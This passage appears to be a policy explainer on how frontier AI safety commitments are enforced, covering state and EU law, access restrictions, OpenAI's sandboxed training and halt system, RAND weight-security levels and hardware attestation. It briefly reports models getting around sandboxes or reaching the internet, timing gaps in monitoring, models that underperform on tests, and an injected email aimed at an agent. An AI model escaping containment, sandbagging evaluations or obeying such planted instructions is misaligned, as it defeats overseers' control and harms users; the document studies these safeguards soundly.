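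New York also narrowed the incidents that companies must report by adopting California's four definitions, as Illinois did. The original text included a critical failure of technical controls and any "unauthorized use" of a model, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. That wording might have covered the Hugging Face hack.

New York kept a regulator. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets up an office, funded by large developers, in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years or when a model changes hands. These statements would help anyone checking whether a pledge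 still held after a takeover. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

Illinois has the strongest check of the three states. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 7 July 2026. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law, including failures to follow the company's own framework. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

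An audit makes it harder for the company to break a promise unnoticed. If the auditor found that the company had skipped T, the attorney general would have evidence to act on. In California, that evidence has to come from leaks or the company's honest disclosure. However, the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may lack reliable ways to check some technical claims.

In all three states, a company can choose to follow a federal standard instead of the state rule if a state agency designates the standard as equivalent, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. The federal standard can be non-binding guidance, but a company that chooses it and then departs from it violates state law. Federal guidance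 could therefore carry penalties, which the White House accord lacks. Congress could also override the state laws altogether.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a binding regulation that places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

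The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework, much as in California, and give it to the Commission's AI Office.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing gives a company a more predictable way to comply, but not immunity. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way and can expect more questions.

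| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Start | What a signatory gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Nothing to sign |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general, with an office in the financial services department | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | Nothing to sign |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | Nothing to sign |
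| EU, AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | An accepted way to show compliance |

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall it. Perhaps the biggest difference is that a Californian court would ask whether the company followed its framework, whereas the Commission can also ask whether the framework does enough to reduce the risk. A company that deletes T from its framework still has to satisfy the Commission that its other measures are adequate.

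These powers exist only in law so far, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. A cautious grader would give credit for the legal duty and the size of the possible fines, but would wait for evidence of how readily the Commission imposes them before giving more.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer law can apply to some promises that no AI statute covers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The speaker doesn't have to intend to deceive.

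Deception is easiest to show when a company makes a false claim about the present, such as advertising that it runs T on every model when it skipped the last two. It is harder to show with a promise like "We will not release a model that fails T", because a company can make a promise sincerely and later change its mind. The case is stronger if the company never meant to keep the promise, or left it on its website after deciding to ignore it. A company that openly withdraws the promise before releasing such a model has a much better defence. Vague hopes, such as an aim to develop AI responsibly, are unlikely to mislead anyone about a specific fact.

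Materiality is a further obstacle, because a deceptive statement must be likely to affect a customer's choice. Parents may well choose a chatbot because its maker calls it safe for children, but few people choose one because of its maker's policy on biological weapons tests. A bank or hospital that asked for the safety framework before signing a contract might have a better claim. The FTC usually responds to a first deceptive statement by obtaining an order that requires the company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys.

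SB 53 removes much of this difficulty in California. The attorney general can punish a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, without showing that it influenced any customer.

States have their own deception laws, which have produced the most visible enforcement against an AI company so far. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida also alleges negligence and fraud, and seeks court orders, damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October with similar claims about safety (Tech Policy Press,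 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These are accusations, and they concern harm to users more than promises about frontier risks.

The Florida fine of up to $10,000 per violation is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but a state may try to count each affected customer as a separate violation. Ten thousand violations at the full rate would come to $100 million. Customers can sometimes sue as well. In New York they can sue over deceptive practices, while only the attorney general can act against unfair or abusive ones, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*. A misled customer might therefore have a claim there even though the RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

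### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. This was the fastest government action of the year, but it did not enforce any published safety commitment. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or, in many cases, shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. They are poorly suited to an online service with customers in many countries, because a company may struggle to keep the service running for some people and not others.

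An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, whatever the order calls it, because a company that has seen the government pull a rival's best models will hesitate to release its own without some sign of approval. But no general rule requires a company to apply for permission, and Anthropic had its models back within three weeks. An ordinary licensing system would also have published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still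 refusing to release information about the framework.

The June action shows that the federal government can stop a model in a way that SB 53 does not authorize. This power does little to strengthen a pledge about T, because officials apply their own criteria and might block a model that passed T or allow one that failed it. Outsiders can't predict what officials will decide, so a grader should treat the power as a separate constraint on the company, not as backing for its promises.

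### Proposals to strengthen California's law

On 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed to give California emergency shutdown authority over AI, set baseline safety standards for developers and require outside oversight. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that his plan would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models.

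Baseline standards would address the central weakness of SB 53, because a company could no longer remove a requirement by editing its own framework. Their effect would depend on who wrote them and how precise they were. Shutdown authority would let the state intervene before any fine applied. Newsom's plan and AB 1, a California bill from December 2026, are proposals, and neither should raise the grade of any commitment until it becomes law.

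## Restrictions on who can reach a model and what it can reach

Most laws that back safety commitments punish a company after it breaks a commitment. Access restrictions work earlier, by keeping people away from a dangerous model or the model away from systems it could damage. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, lists five practices that developers use against terrorists, criminals and other non-state attackers: access control, monitoring, filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, and testing it before release.

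Companies usually combine several restrictions. The table starts with the model weights because anyone with a copy of them can ignore most of the other restrictions. The last column is a rough judgment about a company that runs its models on servers it controls.

| Layer | What it prevents | Who can lift it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected weights | Outsiders running their own copy | The developer, by publishing the weights | Hours, and for good |
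| Use only through the company's servers | Customers using or changing the model unobserved | The developer, by letting a customer host the model | Days or weeks |
| Identity checks and approved-user programmes | Strangers using the riskiest abilities | The developer, one customer at a time or for everyone | Minutes |
| Staged release | Wide use before the developer has learned from early users | The developer's leadership | A day |
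| Filters on requests and answers | Users getting help with particular dangerous tasks | The developer, for everyone or for chosen customers | Minutes |
| Limits on the model's network access | The model reaching outside systems | The developer's engineers, or managers who instruct them | Minutes to hours |

### From the weights to the filters

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why thieves would want a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone who had a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but the weights are easier to guard because they fill terabytes of storage, which gives a company a better chance of noticing or blocking the transfer.

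If customers can use a model only by sending requests to the company's servers, the company can log those requests, refuse some of them and close customers' accounts. It can also withdraw the model from everyone at once, as the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to do in June 2026. The company gives up much of this control if it lets a customer host the model.

Identity checks keep some people out, but they also let a company relax its filters for others. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three tiers in May 2026, according to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blogger's digest of the company's announcements. Most users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders, who might need to analyse malicious software, got a version that refused less often. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people with permission to test a system by attacking it. Anyone grading the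 filters needs to know how many customers have a relaxed version and how carefully the company vetted them.

Filters are programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. They can block a request or pass it to a less capable model. They are the easiest layer for an outsider to test, since any customer can submit a forbidden request, but a successful test is no evidence that the filter will still be in place next month.

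### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to approved organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. The company said in its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it did not plan to make this model generally available. It hoped to release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a less risky model first. Willison found the risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

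The programme's members included companies, nonprofits, researchers and maintainers of widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, each was using the model on a large scale within the first weeks. Anthropic then began shifting its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 came with filters for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When a filter blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got another new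 model, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

Anthropic kept to the wording of its April statement, since Fable 5 was a different model and came with the kind of safeguards it had described. An Anthropic product manager told Fortune that the company released the model because it had become more confident in those safeguards. The company had also tested the filters extensively by trying to get past them. That may be a good reason for the release, but Anthropic had set the condition for ending the restriction, built the safeguards meant to meet it, and judged that they did. The April announcement gave no score that the filters had to reach, so an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards improved quickly or the company became more willing to accept the risk.

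This restriction was still stronger than a promise to be careful, because from April to June a criminal who wanted to use Mythos Preview had to get into an approved organisation or steal the model.

### Training without the internet

The last layer restricts the model itself. This layer matters more as models learn to use software tools and attack computer systems, because a model with these skills can do damage during training, before it is released. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, during development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers help with better practices but says it does not want to make them mandatory.

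In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI describes its own restrictions during research, use by staff, and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises it in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates the job from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find.

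These barriers apply only to the research stage. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI lets its staff use it for ordinary work before releasing it to the public. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, and OpenAI continues to monitor it. Someone who read only that OpenAI trains its models offline might wrongly assume that they stay offline until release.

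OpenAI can also stop a research job through a central system called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works:

1. A monitoring system that finds a serious problem sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
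3. The software refuses, and the job can't continue.

This takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. Researchers can't disable it by leaving a stop function out of their own programs, since the check happens in the shared software. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from covered jobs. Coverage includes all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other jobs. The company has separate arrangements for taking customer services offline.

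The 35 seconds start when OpenAI decides to intervene, and reaching that decision can take much longer. In August the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced a concern. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. Even if everyone met these targets, a job could run for about an hour before the halt began. In the September episode that led to OpenAI's eleven-day pause, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job kept running for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

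Restrictions of every kind can fail, and OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training only after a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

The restrictions are also expensive to maintain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce their output. A company under pressure from competitors could save a lot of money by monitoring less, and outsiders might not notice.

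### Strong against users, weak against the company

An access restriction stays in force without anyone acting, whereas a promise to vet customers fails if staff forget or are too busy. Once a company has built the check into its service, unapproved customers stay out until someone deliberately changes the setting. Other employees may notice the change, and it may leave a record.

Good security can also restrict individual employees quite tightly. RAND recommends, among other measures, requiring several people to authorise sensitive access to the weights and limiting staff to software that makes copying difficult. These measures might stop a single disgruntled engineer from publishing the model, but if the company's leaders decide to publish it, the same engineer can do so through the approved procedure.

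In response to the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Research teams could not continue these jobs on their own authority, but OpenAI chose both the restriction and the conditions for lifting it.

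The post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes a similar case, in which OpenAI stopped staff from using a model that had got around its sandbox and restored access weeks later. The post argues that the usual condition for resuming, that risk has fallen to an "acceptable level", is circular. Apart from RAND's levels for protecting weights, it found no framework that specifies what would have to be true before resuming. The closest proposal it found, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping but does not define what counts as adequate for each dangerous capability.

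A company could make its restrictions harder to lift by publishing such conditions in advance and giving an outside body a veto that the company can't revoke. A law can provide that, and in principle so could hardware that binds the company itself.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that some restrictions exist. Customers can check whether they can download the weights or get past a filter, but they can't see whether a training cluster is connected to the internet or whether anyone has tested the halt system this month. These restrictions may be very effective, but the public has only the company's word for them.

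### Why published weights can't be recalled

Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can download them. One benefit is that hospitals and banks can run the model on their own computers without sending confidential data to its developer. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes in a report on open weights that running a model independently of its developer also makes it harder to monitor how people use or misuse it.

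Every later restriction in the table depends on requests passing through the developer's servers. A better filter protects only the people who use the official service, and a banned customer can carry on with a downloaded copy. Deleting the original file has no effect on the copies, and the developer has no way to find them all or prove that their owners have erased them. People can also retrain a copy to remove the refusals the developer trained into it. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

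Legal action can slow the spread of some models. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so takedown requests may reach some of the important copies. Smaller or rarely used models are harder to suppress this way. Someone could also keep the file of even a very large model and run it later, when suitable computers are cheaper.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't keep promises to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, block new kinds of misuse, or limit access to trusted users. Graders should therefore stop counting these promises for that model on the day of publication, however well the company ran its restrictions before then. A pledge to test the model before publishing the weights can still have force, because the company can still decide not to publish at that point.

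Theft has the same effect, except that the thief may keep the copy private, so others may not know that the developer's restrictions no longer cover every copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's security levels grade protections for model weights by the type of attacker they should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
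|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
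| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class of attacker. A defence generally enters the scale at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters.

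RAND's security levels are useful for grading because each one describes who the company can keep out. A company that claims SL3 is claiming that its own employees probably can't steal the model, whereas "We take security seriously" could mean almost anything. A claim of SL2 doesn't include protection against employees, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The levels also discourage averaging strong protections with weak ones. Strong network security doesn't compensate for an unguarded building, and an extra copy of the weights in a poorly protected place can undo precautions everywhere else. *Security*, a talk by the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. A company that did so would miss RAND's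 SL2 benchmark on that point, even if its data centres met a much higher one.

RAND's experts largely agreed on what security levels SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND accordingly says that the first four levels "can likely thwart" the attackers they are meant to stop, but only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. RAND also warns that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company may reach the same level of protection by other means, so a grader can't simply count the measures it has adopted.

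In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. In May 2026, a group that had worked with AI laboratories and government partners published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying suitable hardware. If a company promises SL5 for a model it expects to finish next year, a grader can reasonably ask whether construction has started.

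SL1 to SL5 cover only the theft and copying of weights. A laboratory at SL5 could still sell dangerous help through its ordinary service or decide to publish the model. A competitor could also learn how to build a similar model without taking the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five parallel levels for protecting that know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because an employee can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation. At the higher levels, companies would have to limit what each researcher knows, and eventually restrict travel and remote work.

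### The levels companies promise and the levels they reach

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both map their security commitments to RAND's levels, according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*. This makes the commitments easier to compare, but the match may be only partial. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, while Anthropic's stricter security standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so it appears to fall short of full SL3, even if it meets or exceeds that level against outside criminals.

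Protection from state-backed thieves falls under SL4 or SL5. Anthropic now only recommends this protection to the industry as a whole, so a grader should not credit the company with a firm commitment to either level.

Finding out what level a company has reached is harder still. Anthropic reports that it applies its stricter standard, so readers know which attackers it means to stop, but its report isn't an independent finding that it can stop them. The low scores for weight security in the White House study don't establish a company's level either, since they partly reflect how little companies publish.

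A company could, without helping thieves, publish the security level it is aiming for, the date of its last outside test and the class of attacker the testers imitated. Until it does, a grader can record the level it has promised but should mark the level it has reached as unknown.

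## Technical guarantees that bind the company itself

OpenAI can remove the system that halts its research jobs, because OpenAI runs it. A technical guarantee has to work even when the company's leaders want to break their promise. Hardware that could provide such a guarantee for frontier model training is still being designed, but some of its parts are already on sale. Most designs start from attestation, in which a device provides cryptographically signed evidence of what it is and what software it runs.

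### How attestation works

Suppose a company says that its public service runs only the version of a model that passed test T. Customers see only the answers. The company could publish its logs, but the software that wrote them is the software under suspicion. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, says of such self-reports that "the witness is also the suspect". Attestation takes its evidence from hardware that the company can't rewrite:

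1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, but nobody should be able to read it out. The manufacturer vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The chip combines the hashes into one measurement, which depends on exactly what loaded and in what order.
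3. A verifier, ideally independent of the company, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, so the company can't reuse a report from a day when the machine was running the right software.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a value that the parties agreed on beforehand.
5. A customer or regulator reads the verifier's result and decides whether to rely on the machine.

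Sokolov tested this with a simulated security chip. The verifier accepted a genuine report and flagged one in which the model's measurement had changed. It also rejected a replayed old report and a forged record of an AI agent's actions attached to a genuine report. The steps appear to work together, but a simulated chip offers no physical protection, and the test used a stand-in for the model file. In a real service, the measurement covers the model only if engineers include the weights in it, and not all of them do.

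### What a signed report can prove

A matching report shows that a genuine chip had loaded particular software when it signed. If that software also counts operations, the report can support claims about how much computing a training run used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how this could work across many chips. Each device would attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result it passes on, stating how much computing went into that result. A verifier could then follow the receipts back to the random numbers training started from and add up the computing they record, without counting the same work twice.

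It is harder to prove that a company did not do something, such as train a very large model in secret, because the company would have to account for what all its chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the final step as showing that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The verifier might rerun a sample of the declared work to check the records, but would need a computer that both sides trust with the company's secrets.

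A signed report doesn't show that the software works well, because a filter with a serious bug still produces the correct measurement. The chip also can't detect whether its output will do harm. When someone uses a model to search a program for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether they plan to repair the flaws or exploit them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation also doesn't reveal where the machine is.

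Attestation alone also doesn't stop a company from moving its work to machines that send no reports. The missing reports matter only if customers or regulators treat them as a breach.

### Enclaves on today's AI chips

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the administrators' software. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and attestation lets outsiders verify what is running inside. Enclaves are mainly used commercially to let customers process private data on a cloud provider's machines without the provider seeing it. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are all building such services for AI models, and describes purely cryptographic alternatives as too slow for interactive use.

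For a safety commitment, the more useful property is that the operator can't secretly alter what runs inside the enclave. Once outsiders have checked the software, the company can shut the enclave down but can't swap the model or disable a filter without changing the measurement.

Enclaves used to be too small or slow for large models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. They ran the same work with the protection on and off. With it on, answering users' requests was about 1 to 3 percent slower and training was 10 to 13 percent slower. When the software was poorly configured, the slowdown was 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing a small slowdown, but running the same work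 both ways makes the comparison fairly convincing. They did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack.

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips across many machines. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a whole server rack. At the January launch, the company expected partners to offer the system from the second half of 2026 (CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026)). In June, an Nvidia talk at the CC Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of processors and switches as one trusted system.

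### Audits inside an enclave

Safety tests often involve two parties with secrets to protect. The developer doesn't want the auditor to copy the model's weights. The auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose putting both secrets into one enclave:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
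2. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both in encrypted form, after using attestation to check the enclave's software.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score. It signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log. It then signs each answer together with the audit score.

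If T is the test, outsiders could confirm that the model answering them is the one that passed, without seeing the weights or the test questions. This would also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that Schnabl and colleagues had compressed to save memory. Because it used an Amazon enclave without a GPU, it produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Each token cost about 48 times as much. Running without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it. Schnabl and colleagues think suitable GPUs could reduce the total to about five times the normal cost, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that it could fall further. Even a fivefold cost would be tolerable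 for a test that a company runs once per release.

Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent, so a company that certifies a compressed model and sells the full one has certified a slightly different model. The design partly addresses this by having an enclave sign a statement that one is a compressed version of the other, but someone still has to judge whether the result for the compressed model applies to the full one.

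Attestation can't improve a weak test, and a model might hide what it can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls it a very difficult open problem to design tests that work on models trained to underperform. A company could also bypass the enclave system and release a model that failed T or never took it. Customers would notice the missing signature, but the model would still run.

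### Locking the chips in advance

To prevent the release, the hardware has to control the chip as well as report on it. The 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block any operation that broke a rule.

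In most discussions, one or more governments set the rules. The papers also describe a version that suits a company's own promises, the binding commitment, which is the time-limited lock that the owner can't revoke and can prove to others. Besides requiring a signed pass on T before release, a rule could make the chips test a model at intervals during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. Another rule could keep the weights encrypted so that only approved devices with the same safeguards could run them. The company then couldn't publish the weights, and a thief would find them hard to use.

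Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain why promises about the future need stronger physical protection than claims about the past. To support a claim about what a chip has already done, the enclosure only has to show whether anyone has tampered with it. But evidence of tampering won't deter a company that has decided to break its promise openly, so a binding commitment needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before anyone can get around the rule. The company could still destroy its own chips, which are very expensive, but it couldn't use them to break the promise.

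The company could still wait for the lock to expire. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that participants promise to renew their locks some time before the current ones end, so that a missed renewal warns the others. Two rivals could also take turns, each locking a few more devices after seeing proof that the other has done so. Matching promises between companies are fragile because each has little idea what the other is doing, and this proof would help with that.

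### A worked example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company promises not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to apply, during the next 90 days. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and is never idle gets through

10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²¹

operations in that time. Reaching 10²⁶ therefore takes about 12,900 chips. If the company has only 10,000 chips and locks them so that they can train only with one another, they can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the 90 days, and the promise holds.

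No real training run keeps every chip fully busy. At 40 percent use, the company would need about 32,000 chips, but a verifier should assume full use in case the company runs its chips more efficiently than expected. Faster chips or longer training could also break the promise. If the chips were five times as fast, about 2,600 would be enough at full use. The original 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations after 116 days, so the company could start training a model under one lock and finish under the next. A rule that counts operations avoids both problems because it totals all the operations used to train a model, regardless of which chips perform them or how many lock periods the training spans.

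Even a perfect count on the locked chips doesn't cover chips that the company hasn't declared. With 13,000 ordinary chips elsewhere, it could carry out the whole run there while the locked chips correctly recorded no violation. If the lock also failed to stop data passing between the two sites, about 2,900 undeclared chips could make up the difference. The undeclared chips might not have to be in one building, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together.

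A company could get such chips legally by renting them from a cloud provider or keeping older ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips, with few or no guarantees, will stay in use for years after new designs arrive. Chips are also smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a smuggling trade worth billions of dollars, with vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

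Checking where chips are would help with this. A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of verifying where advanced chips are, which could be timed replies, inspections or company statements. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

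The Chip Security Act would make it easier to count a company's chips but would not build any rule into them. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill is not to be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

### Contracts that check every action

The guarantees so far concern models and chips. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes one for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, such as by sending email or making payments. The parties write a contract in a formal language that states what must always remain true, for example that total spending stays within a limit. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break the contract, whatever happens in response. A program called the Airlock checks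 the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. The agent finds the proof and doesn't have to be trusted, so the program that checks it, which everyone has to trust, can stay small. The parties also don't have to foresee every dangerous action. If the contract limits total spending, the agent can divide the money among payments in any way, as long as it proves each time that the total, including fees, stays within the limit.

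In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and get a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Neither action has a valid proof, so the Airlock can block both without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick.

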